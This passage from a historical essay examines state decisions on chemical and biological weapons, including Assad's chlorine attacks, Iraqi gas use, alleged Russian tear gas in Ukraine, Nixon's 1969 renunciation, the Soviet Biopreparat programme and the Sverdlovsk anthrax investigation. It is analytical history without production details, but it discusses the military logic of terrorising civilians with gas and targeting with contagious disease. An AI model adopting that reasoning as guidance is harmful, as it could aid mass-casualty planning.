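International investigators looked at far fewer cases but reached firmer findings about them. Joint inquiries by the UN and the OPCW found that Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine. The OPCW's own investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for a sarin attack at Al-Lataminah in 2017 and a chlorine attack at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. These findings cover too few attacks to confirm GPPi's total, but they point to the same culprit and methods.

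Chlorine accounted for 89% of the attacks in the 2019 count, according to Gizmodo's *More Than 300 Chemical Weapons Attacks in Syria*. Syria had surrendered most of its sarin, which was far deadlier, and turned to a gas it could legally own. Chlorine was a poor substitute for killing soldiers, but judging by the number of attacks, it served Assad's purpose well enough.

That purpose was largely to frighten civilians. Schneider and Lütkefend call the strategy "punitive counterinsurgency", meaning that the government punished the people living in rebel areas in order to defeat the rebels among them. It combined gas attacks with ordinary bombing. A family can shelter from bombs in a cellar, but chlorine sinks into cellars, so people had nowhere safe to go. An officer needs to know where his gas will go if he wants to take a particular trench, but precision matters less if he wants a town's inhabitants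 to give up and leave. A cloud that misses the intended street can still frighten them, and the uncertainty may even add to the fear.

### Who bears the harm

Assad had little reason to care that he could barely control where his chlorine gas went. His forces dropped much of it from helicopters on towns they did not hold, so a change of wind usually endangered other Syrians and seldom their own men. The victims had few masks and no gas to retaliate with. The United States fired missiles at Syrian bases in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, but these strikes did not threaten Assad's hold on power.

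Iraq is the harder case, because Iraqi soldiers did suffer from Iraqi gas. But the decision to use it was Saddam's, and they had no say in it. He feared an Iranian breakthrough at Basra, Iraq's second city, much more than he minded gassing some of his own conscripts. American intelligence thought such a breakthrough could bring down the whole Iraqi army.

Iraq did not use its large stocks of gas against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait in early 1991. The coalition's troops had masks and suits, and their governments could have retaliated with far worse. American investigators later concluded that within weeks Iraq used nerve agent against Shia rebels in the south of the country. The weapon was as hard to control in March as in February, but the rebels were far less able than the coalition to protect themselves or retaliate.

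Retaliation explains that contrast better than drift does, and it also better explains the restraint in Europe after 1939. Lack of control restrains a state mainly when the weapon harms the state itself and the harm reaches the people who decide whether to use it. Gas rarely harmed those people because its worst uncontrolled effects were local. A ruler in a distant capital could let them fall on his own infantry, the enemy or a population he already regarded as hostile.

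### What Assad left behind

Some of the harm outlasted Assad's rule, and again it fell on other people. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new government opened sites he had kept closed to inspectors. The OPCW suspects that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 he declared were part of the programme. Ammon News' *Assad's Chemical Weapons Remnants Threaten Civilians at Over 100 Sites in Syria* quotes Mohammad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, warning that many are near towns and could accidentally poison people.

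In May 2026 searchers in Syria found more than 70 rockets and bombs and raw materials for sarin, and the authorities detained 18 suspects, according to Statement's *OPCW finds undeclared chemical weapons in Syria*. Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs in August. Ibrahim's (2026) *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* reports that Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, described this as the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November her inspectors found more equipment that they believe belonged to the chemical weapons programme. The OPCW had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after Assad's government missed a deadline to give a full account of its weapons, and restored those rights in July 2026.

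The remaining worry is who controls what is left. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told Army Times for *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) that former officials may still have access to materials or know where they are. Israel bombed suspected stocks after Assad fell to keep them from militants, and Katoub complains that the bombing has made the remnants harder to trace. He does not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

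### Tear gas in Ukraine

The most serious current dispute under the Convention concerns Russia's war in Ukraine. The OPCW has confirmed three times that samples from the front contained CS, a common tear gas. The first finding, in November 2024, concerned a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. The second, in February 2025, covered three incidents in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The third, in June 2025, covered seven more samples, including the remains of a drone. Ukraine supplied the samples, and the laboratory results did not establish who had used the gas.

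In November 2026, a Ukrainian investigation linked tear gas used against Ukrainian troops to the Russian military. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first to do so. The investigation focused on an incident in September 2024 and used a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a tear gas grenade dropping onto Ukrainian troops. Ukraine claims about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, of which 3,000 left soldiers needing medical care. That total comes from one side in the war, and the OPCW has tested samples from only a few of the incidents.

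Russia denies using banned munitions. Its envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent, in January and April 2026. The United States had accused Russia of using the same chemical in 2024.

If the Ukrainian account is right, Russia has found a way to use gas with little difficulty controlling it. A drone can drop a grenade into one trench while its operator stays well away, and CS seldom kills. Western intelligence services believe Russia uses the gas to drive soldiers into the open so that its troops can shoot them, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Neither side has been shown to have used nerve agents in almost five years of war.

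On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of toxic chemicals in Ukraine and asked for the perpetrators to be identified through the OPCW's own procedures. OPCW staff cannot open such an inquiry on their own initiative. The director-general reminded member states in October 2025 that the Convention leaves that decision to them.

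## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

Unlike gas, a contagious disease might eventually reach the ruler who ordered its use. If lack of control can make a state disarm, it should have done so with biological weapons, and the best-known case at first appears to show that it did. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

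No treaty required Nixon to renounce biological weapons, and he asked no other country for anything in return. Many secret papers from the months before his decision have since become public, so readers can compare the reason he gave with what his officials told one another.

### What the United States had

The American programme began in 1942. In the spring of 1944 Winston Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 anthrax bombs to drop on Germany if Hitler used biological weapons first. They built a large plant in Indiana to make them, but the war ended before it was ready. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control scholar, recounts this in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme.

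By the late 1960s the army had weapons based on two lethal bacteria, three microbes meant to sicken people but not usually kill them, and two toxins (poisons that living things produce). The stocks included 220 pounds of anthrax, according to an inventory described in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report of Nixon's review, describes a more modest arsenal than the large and sophisticated one Tucker describes. It records that the United States kept no large inventory of dried agents, owned eight devices for releasing them from aircraft, and had no missiles to carry them. The biological programme cost about $36 million a year, compared with $172 million for the chemical programme, though much of the latter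 went on tear gas, herbicides and protective equipment. Spending on biological research had peaked at $39 million in 1964 and then fallen by about a quarter.

The two descriptions are compatible because the army had spent 25 years learning to make and test these weapons, but nobody had paid for enough of them to fight a war.

The government also had no clear purpose for the weapons. Under a 1959 policy paper, the United States would be prepared to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they made its forces more effective, if the president agreed. The government withdrew that paper in January 1963 and never replaced it. In 1966 the secretary of defense was still proposing that the country maintain both offensive and defensive capabilities.

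### Sheep, Okinawa and Vietnam

In March 1968 nerve agent drifted out of Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, and killed thousands of sheep on nearby grazing land. Tucker puts the number at 3,000, while Ramsden (1971), an army major, puts it at more than 6,000 in a staff college thesis, *The Ban on Biological Weapons*. In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, the Japanese island that the United States still governed, and exposed 23 soldiers and a civilian, none of whom died. Few people outside the army had known that the gas was there.

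The Vietnam War had already made chemical and biological weapons controversial. American forces were using tear gas to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and herbicides to clear vegetation along roads and rivers. Thousands of scientists had signed a petition against this in 1967. In the summer of 1969, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove the entire $16 million authorization for offensive chemical and biological research (Wright, 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*), and amendments in August were intended to restrict open-air tests.

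Almost all of this anger was about chemicals. Nerve agent killed the sheep and leaked on Okinawa, and no one was using germs in Vietnam. The biological programme had accidents too, but they happened indoors and were becoming rarer. An army study cited by Ramsden counted 370 accidental infections at Fort Detrick, the programme's main research centre, in Maryland, between 1943 and 1959, and 50 between 1960 and 1968.

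The army lost control of its chemical weapons in accidents that became public, but the president responded by giving up biological weapons. If the accidents had driven the decision, nerve gas would have been the obvious weapon to abandon.

### The review

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review on 30 April 1969. He was worried about the programmes, the policy behind them and how both looked to the public, and he expected the criticism to get worse. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed. His *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), issued on 28 May, gave the departments until 5 September to report. The Okinawa leak added to the pressure, but it came six weeks after the memorandum and so cannot have started the review.

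Laird's own department then held it up. Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Meanwhile Laird told his staff to stop using the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together. The shared name had given them a shared reputation. Once officials had separated them, the president could give up biological weapons and keep chemical ones.

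Scientists were also pressing for renunciation. Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, gave him papers arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of little use. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, reminded Kissinger that the President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended that summer that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. DuBridge also wanted any such decision widely publicized, because he thought years of muddled policy had made the public cynical.

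Senior officials discussed a draft report for 90 minutes on 30 October and sent it back for changes. The final version is dated 10 November, and the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, met to discuss it on 18 November. According to the State Department's summary of the minutes, the meeting was mostly about chemical weapons. Little disagreement remained about biological weapons. A summary written by the Council's staff for the October meeting shows that every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, favoured limiting the biological programme to defensive research.

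### Whether anyone could control them

The advisers disagreed about how biological weapons would perform. The Science Advisory Committee found them slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and worried that a microbe might mutate after release, or settle in wild animals and remain a danger to people long after the war. A military options paper described the weapons as reliable and controllable.

The National Security Council staff sided mostly with the scientists. They called the weapons "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area, and "relatively unreliable", because the effects were hard to predict. They also noted that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group put the uncertain "control of the area of effect" at the top of its arguments against keeping lethal biological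 weapons. But it added in a footnote, presumably to satisfy the military, that tests had shown control to be possible except in a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's cities and economy. Even in other attacks, the weapons needed large safety zones.

Part of this dispute was about what control meant. Officers who ran tests considered a weapon controllable if it did roughly what the forecast predicted. The scientists wanted to know whether anyone could stop it from doing more. A weapon that infects a whole city every time is perfectly reliable, but its owner cannot spare the hospitals or stop the disease once it is released. The footnote also conceded a good deal, because it claimed control for every use except strategic use, which the staff summary described as the main use of lethal biological weapons.

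Tucker calls Nixon's public explanation "demonstrably false", mainly on the evidence of secret field trials. In 1964 the military carried out 20 night-time tests over the Pacific, using caged monkeys as subjects, and found that biological weapons could threaten the populations of entire cities. Other trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of weather. Tucker adds that none of the diseases in the American arsenal passed from person to person, so they could not have caused the global epidemics Nixon warned of.

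The trials are strong evidence against calling biological weapons unpredictable, but much weaker evidence against calling them uncontrollable. If anything, a weapon that can make people ill across a whole city is harder to confine than a weak one, and the staff summary described biological weapons as both far-reaching and hard to control. Test conditions were also easier than those in war. The testers worked over open water and could wait for a steady breeze, while Haig at Loos had to attack on the day the French had chosen. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group still found considerable uncertainty about how terrain and weather would affect particular agents.

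Tucker is right about contagion, and Nixon exaggerated if he meant the weapons that the United States actually had. But "demonstrably false" is too strong. Nixon was speaking of biological warfare in general, which his statement described fairly, and another country could have chosen a contagious disease. Even a microbe that does not pass between people can persist in animals, which was the scientists' concern.

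Officials had cited the problem of controlling biological weapons in top secret papers weeks before Nixon gave it as a reason publicly. Because the officials had no public audience to impress, those papers are better evidence that control mattered than anything in the history of poison gas, where it is hard to find a government that gave up the weapon for this reason even in private.

### How much the other reasons explain

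Control was only one part of the staff's case. The National Security Council summary concluded that lethal biological weapons had no clearly defined military use because they were unreliable and uncontrollable, would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and were too slow for retaliation. The victims of an attack would first have to notice it, then strike back, then wait for the enemy to fall ill. This delay weakened the usual justification for keeping such weapons, which was that the threat of retaliation would deter others from using them.

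The staff might well have reached the same conclusion if the weapons had been perfectly controllable, because the weapons would still have been slow and the United States would still have had thousands of nuclear warheads. Churchill's request in 1944 suggests that governments without nuclear weapons would pursue biological ones even if they were hard to control. Anthrax was no easier to confine then than in 1969, but the Allies had no nuclear weapons, and two democratic governments set about producing hundreds of thousands of anthrax bombs.

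Nuclear weapons cannot explain the timing, however. The United States had owned them since 1945 and had kept working on biological weapons for another 24 years. Neither the wind nor the nuclear arsenal changed much in 1969, but biological weapons were getting more publicity, and senators were asking about them. A government can keep a weapon of little value for decades if nobody asks about it. The staff summary judged the political consequences of a full biological capability "unacceptable" and found no offsetting military advantage.

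Nixon also cared about getting credit for the decision. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that the president had Kissinger brief the White House staff the next day to impress on them that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved this. Wampler notes, with some surprise, that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs.

The armed services put up only moderate resistance. Laird acknowledged to the *New York Times* that he had overcome opposition from the chiefs, but Ramsden found no public military criticism after Nixon announced the decision. The case for keeping the weapons, according to the interagency report, was that they might deter an enemy, that they cost very little, and that rebuilding the capability would take years. Non-lethal agents might also help before an amphibious landing, or be more humane than shelling. These were arguments for keeping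 the weapons in case they proved useful, and none identified a military task that required them.

The Vietnam War gave the administration another reason to act. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the secret National Security Council order that put Nixon's decision into effect, exempts tear gas and herbicides from the renunciation of first use. Wright reads the decision as partly a compromise, in which the United States gave up the weapons with the least military value and kept the chemicals it was using every day. North Vietnam called the announcement a cruel fraud for the same reason. This motive fits the mismatch between the accidents and the response, because a government criticized over chemicals could show that it had listened without giving up any chemical it wanted.

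Another argument for giving up the weapons was that they worked too well. Only a few countries could afford nuclear weapons, but germs were cheap, and a poor country that learned to use them could threaten a rich one. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department official, told a symposium in October 1969 that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would tend to reduce American power, because the United States would lose the advantages of its nuclear and conventional forces. Wright thinks this argument may have been decisive, and Tucker also finds that plausible. On this reading, Nixon was sending other governments a misleading message that germs were not worth the trouble.

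The United States did have an interest in keeping cheap biological weapons out of the hands of poor countries. Officials discussed how easily other countries could acquire simple biological weapons, and they argued that if the United States gave up its own, it should try to get others to promise the same. But the interagency report lists uncertain control first among its arguments against keeping a lethal capability, and does not include the danger of a poor country's cheap weapon. Swyter had left the government by the time he spoke. The idea may have influenced Kissinger or Nixon without being written down, but there is more evidence for the simpler explanation that the weapons were of little use to the United States.

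The renunciation could also have encouraged other countries to seek biological weapons. Nixon's speech might have made the weapons look worth having to a foreign general, as the 1925 ban had to Shiro Ishii. Tucker nonetheless believes that many more states would have sought them if the United States had kept its own.

Ramsden, writing less than two years after the event, concluded that problems in using the weapons were the "final overriding factor" in Nixon's mind. The secret papers, which he had no access to, support this fairly well. But he counted among these problems the unsuitability of germs for retaliation and doubts about whether they would work, as well as the difficulty of controlling them. It seems most likely that poor control helped make the weapons nearly worthless to a nuclear power, and that public criticism then made them not worth keeping.

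### Why chemical weapons stayed

In the same months, the same officials recommended keeping chemical weapons. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, including 13,000 tons of mustard from an earlier generation. Like biological weapons, chemical weapons depended on the weather, and they had caused the accidents that embarrassed the government. If poor control had been reason enough to give up a weapon, the officials should have recommended giving up chemical weapons too.

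Chemical weapons were more useful to an army than biological ones. Nerve agents acted fast enough for a commander to use them in battle and to retaliate in kind against a chemical attack. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group argued that retaliation would force the enemy to fight in the same cumbersome masks and suits as the Americans. American intelligence also believed that about a third of the warheads for the Soviet army's tactical missiles would be chemical in a general nuclear war, and that Soviet forces in Europe were better prepared for chemical warfare than NATO's. It had no comparable evidence about Soviet biological weapons.

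Nuclear weapons could have replaced gas as well, and some officials argued that they should. Others objected that a president whose troops had come under gas attack might then have to choose between a feeble response and a nuclear one. In *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, Mauroni (2014) makes a similar argument for both gas and germ weapons, describing them as a buffer between conventional and nuclear war. Nixon's advisers accepted the argument for gas but not for germs, because a weapon that takes days to work offers little help in the middle of a battle.

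To prevent such accidents, the army was also developing shells whose contents would become poisonous only after firing. Officials expected these to be much safer to store and transport, but they would not be ready until 1974 at the earliest. Until then the Pentagon would keep its existing stocks and make no new ones. The government therefore responded to losing control of nerve gas in Utah and Okinawa as the armies had responded to Loos, by looking for a better version of the weapon. Nobody expected to be able to improve a living microbe in a comparable way.

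Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would never be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended the promise to incapacitating chemicals. He also asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. The country produced no chemical weapons between 1969 and December 1987 but kept its existing stockpile.

### Toxins

The announcement left open whether the renunciation covered toxins. A toxin comes from a living thing but is not alive. It cannot multiply, spread from its victims to others or establish itself in animals, so once released it behaves much like any other poison. Mauroni mentions a meeting at which a navy captain from the State Department had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was and how it differed from a nerve agent.

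The small American stock of toxins included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a toxin that causes severe food poisoning. The Joint Chiefs thought only the food-poisoning toxin was worth further research. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff advised classifying toxins as chemicals, and DuBridge agreed, arguing that the ability to reproduce set biological agents apart. If the administration had followed that advice and done nothing more, it could have kept the toxins, as it had kept nerve gas.

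Nixon gave up toxin weapons on 14 February 1970, and a formal order six days later covered toxins made by chemical synthesis as well as those made by microbes. One reason, the White House explained at the time, was that a plant making toxins in quantity would look much like a plant making germs, so outsiders could not have told whether the United States was keeping its promise to give up germ weapons. Members of Congress had also complained that the 1969 renunciation left toxins out.

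The strongest objection to germs did not apply to toxins. Nixon renounced toxins anyway, because they had little military value and keeping them would have made his earlier promise hard to believe. This is the clearest sign in the episode that a state can renounce a weapon without being especially worried about controlling it.

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept its own small store of biological agents and toxins, including shellfish toxin and 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of President Nixon's orders. Kissinger's staff had spent six months working out what the country's policy should be, but much less attention had gone to who physically held the material.

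### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union and many other countries wanted a single treaty that would also cover chemical weapons, and the talks in Geneva stalled over this until the Soviets changed their position in the spring of 1971. Wright suggests that Nixon's renunciation contributed to that change. Negotiators finished the text that September, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

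Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes, and to destroy any weapons they have. This was a much larger commitment than the Geneva Protocol, which had restricted only the use of such weapons. Fred Iklé, director of the American arms control agency, later told the Senate that the convention would also help keep advances in biology from arousing suspicion, by making clear that nobody could lawfully turn them into weapons.

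The Convention has no inspectors, and members need not prove that they have destroyed anything. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The drafters also had to allow work on vaccines and other defences, which requires handling the same microbes. The same problem had arisen with the American order of 1969, which confined the programme to defensive research but allowed study of offensive methods where necessary to develop a defence. As Wright points out, such a rule separates permitted from forbidden research by the researchers' motive, which an inspector would have had trouble determining even if the treaty had provided for inspections.

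In 1969, before the United States accepted a treaty banning biological weapons, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that the country could not detect violations by its own means, and that agreeing to one unverifiable treaty would make it harder to refuse others. But the group also reasoned that once the United States had given up its own biological weapons, it would be no less safe with a treaty than without one. If another state cheated, the United States would face the same secret weapons it would have faced without a treaty, and it had already decided that nuclear weapons were a better answer to them than biological weapons.

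That reasoning was sound for a state that had no use for biological weapons, but it offered little protection against a government that saw more value in them. The Soviet Union signed the Convention the day it opened for signature while secretly continuing its own programme.

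## The Soviet biological programme and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time Nixon closed the American one. Germs were as slow to act and as hard to confine for Soviet forces as for American ones, and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so these facts were not enough on their own to make a government disarm.

The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928. In Russia's three major wars since 1904, the last of them the civil war, disease had caused more casualties than weapons. By the late 1960s the programme was small and achieving little. Raymond Zilinskas, who spent years interviewing its former scientists, suggests in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that most of the Defence Ministry's highest officials had come to think nuclear weapons far superior. One of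 the scientists recalled that the military command considered ending the programme. Nixon's advisers made much the same case against biological weapons, but the people who made it in Moscow failed to end the programme.

### Biopreparat

Two men did most to revive the programme. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories kept genetics out of Soviet teaching until 1964. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, above all in genetic engineering, which Western scientists were then inventing. Colleagues credited him with saying that the party would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. The remark may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his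 co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win over the leadership.

The other man was Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and general who had run the programme since the 1950s. Genetic engineering gave him an answer to the sceptics in his own ministry. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, took little interest in military detail and let the Ministry of Defence decide which weapons it needed.

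The Soviet leadership approved a much larger programme between 1969 and 1971, and a top-secret order of 1971 called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, to carry out a large part of it. Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, but it answered to a directorate of the General Staff headed by Smirnov. The armed forces kept their own biological institutes, including one at Sverdlovsk that produced germs in bulk. Biopreparat added research on a scale the military could not have managed alone. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes Biopreparat's main project as an attempt to create strains of disease that had never existed in nature.

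FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the expanded Soviet programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. The American arsenal of 1969 was based on five microbes and two toxins, while Zilinskas lists fifteen microbes that the expanded Soviet programme turned into weapons, some of them against livestock. The only available staff figure, as many as 65,000 people, is weaker. It comes from a review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and it covers the whole period from 1928 to 1992.

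Almost everything outsiders know about the programme comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. The officers who directed the programme have discussed it only to deny that it existed or was offensive, and their papers are still secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas based their 2012 history on interviews, some Communist Party papers, and declassified American and British documents. Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, notes that both historians regard the existing picture as incomplete and many of the primary sources as flawed.

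The best-known insider account is *Biohazard* (1999), a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former senior official of Biopreparat. But Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. His memoir is therefore better evidence of what the laboratories did than of why Soviet leaders wanted them.

### How Moscow read the American decision

Many Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had stopped. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation of four to former American weapons laboratories that the government was converting to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told weapons scientists in compulsory briefings that the Americans were still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The usual story was that Washington had closed its military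 laboratories and quietly moved the work to universities and private companies. Moscow was doing something very similar with Biopreparat, which may have made the story easier to believe.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known better, since they saw the raw reports, but may not have told the people below them. Soviet military intelligence also tended to exaggerate American capabilities, which helped generals get money for their projects.

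*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that American intelligence spread false stories of a secret American programme after 1969. Soviet officials appear to have increased their production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the United States was doing the same, so the stories may have contributed to the Soviet build-up.

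The belief that the Americans were lying about giving up their biological weapons probably explains part of the Soviet expansion, especially the work on anthrax. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, who were determined backers of the programme, would have wanted it anyway. But the belief did prevent Nixon's reasons from persuading anyone in Moscow, because officials who held it had no reason to trust the Americans when they called the weapons uncontrollable.

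### Why poor control did not deter

Soviet leaders had known for decades that germs could escape. In 1937 the deputy director of the army's biological institute caught plague in the laboratory without realising it, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin judged the institute a danger to the capital and moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. In the early 1970s, as the expansion began, smallpox virus drifted from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea to a research ship. A scientist on board carried the disease back to port, where several people died of it.

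Neither accident turned the Soviet government against biological weapons, perhaps partly because of how it planned to use them. Nixon's advisers had objected that nobody could confine a disease to its target. That problem would have mattered most on the battlefield, and the Soviet Union developed no biological weapons for use there. It wanted them for targets far behind the front and for enemy cities in an all-out nuclear war.

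In about 1970, the Soviet General Staff believed that the United States would come out of a nuclear war in much better condition than the Soviet Union. Smallpox or plague released over a few North American cities might then spread among the survivors and slow the country's recovery, so contagion was an advantage. The Soviet Union was partly protected because an ocean separated it from the target and nearly all its citizens had been vaccinated against smallpox. This protection was far from complete, since a large epidemic can cross an ocean, but a government planning for the aftermath of a nuclear war would have had more urgent worries.

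China was a harder target because it shared a long border with the Soviet Union, and the two countries had fought over that border in 1969. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China was the intended victim. Zilinskas reasons that a disease less able to pass between people would have made more sense there, because a contagious one could have spread through neighbouring countries where fewer people were vaccinated.

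If this account is right, Soviet planners did care about control, but they dealt with it by choosing diseases according to how far away the target was. The evidence is thin, because none of the scientists had seen a war plan. They were either repeating what military colleagues had told them or guessing. No one outside the Russian Defence Ministry can say whether the General Staff worked out the consequences this carefully.

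Secrecy also protected the programme from the kind of pressure that had built up in Washington. The Soviet government classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because the programme was about to become illegal. Zilinskas cites a two-volume study of Soviet planning, based mainly on interviews conducted between 1990 and 1993 with former senior planners and analysts, in which the words "biology" and "biological" never appear. A Soviet official who thought germ weapons were reckless would usually not have known that his government was making them. The few people who knew about the programme included the generals who ran it and the scientists whose laboratories it funded.

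Because the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons secret, they could not deter anyone, and deterrence was the most common justification for keeping such weapons. Secrecy did offer the chance to surprise an enemy who had no defence ready. That is a reason to hold weapons one might actually use, and it makes the Soviet programme look less like a precaution than the American one had been.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

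On Monday 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from the army's biological institute in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The institute stood in the south of the city, inside a military area called Compound 19. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports, citing local sources, that the safety filters had failed during routine maintenance.

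People in the south of the city began to fall ill two days later, with fever, coughing and difficulty breathing. Most who died did so within about three days of their first symptoms. The military had told doctors nothing, and they did not have laboratory confirmation of anthrax until 11 April. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that health officials could have saved more lives if they had known the cause. The doctors at Bari in 1943 had also not been told what they were treating.

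The city set aside a hospital for the patients and buried the dead in a separate part of a cemetery, in coffins packed with chlorinated lime. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, the police shot stray dogs, and workers laid asphalt over several unpaved streets. Clinics offered vaccination to 59,000 people, and about 80% accepted at least one dose. Officials warned people about uninspected meat and burned any they found at checkpoints on the roads into the city.

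After reports of the outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980, Soviet journals published the official explanation, which was that people had eaten meat from infected animals or touched the animals. This was believable because anthrax occurs naturally among livestock in the region. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a weapons plant, and the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had urged Kissinger to renounce biological weapons, to help assess the evidence, as Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts.

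In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States to defend the official account. They described 96 cases, 79 in the gut and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson and several people who later worked with him heard them and found the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

### Finding the source

Meselson got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed, and his team first went there in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relies on other sources. The Russian government had compiled a list of 68 dead to compensate their families. The team compared this list with gravestones, hospital lists and notes from 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of the dead.

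Russian pathologists who had performed the autopsies supplied the first strong evidence against the claim that tainted meat caused the outbreak. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that their findings showed the victims had breathed in the spores. This ruled out food as the cause of these deaths but did not establish where the spores came from.

To find the source, the team mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They placed most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. They then moved three workers from their workplaces, which were outside the affected area, to their homes, which were inside it. This put 60 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Most of the other six had jobs or other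 reasons that could have taken them into the strip.

The cases of five men who lived and worked elsewhere helped to date the leak. All five had attended classes for military reservists at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of 2 April, and the men went home each evening, so they had probably breathed in the spores during the day that week.

The team checked weather records from the city's airport and found that the wind had blown along the strip on only one day, 2 April, between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness on 4 April. During the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. Sheep and cattle had also died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. An infected herd or a shipment of bad meat would hardly have produced a straight line of human and animal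 cases leading back to a military laboratory.

The investigators confirmed 66 deaths and identified 11 survivors. They removed three names from the government's list after new tissue examinations did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and they added an unidentified man. Other estimates run as high as 300 deaths. The team did not interview anyone in Compound 19, so it could have missed deaths there, but it counted individual cases and checked them against several sources. The Soviet physicians' explanation was false, but their figure of 64 deaths was almost right. No victim was younger than 24, and the team could not explain why.

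The map showed where the anthrax came from, but not what the institute was doing with it. Military officials told the Russian press that they had been working on a better vaccine. Zilinskas, drawing on later testimony, states that the institute's main job was to produce germs for weapons.

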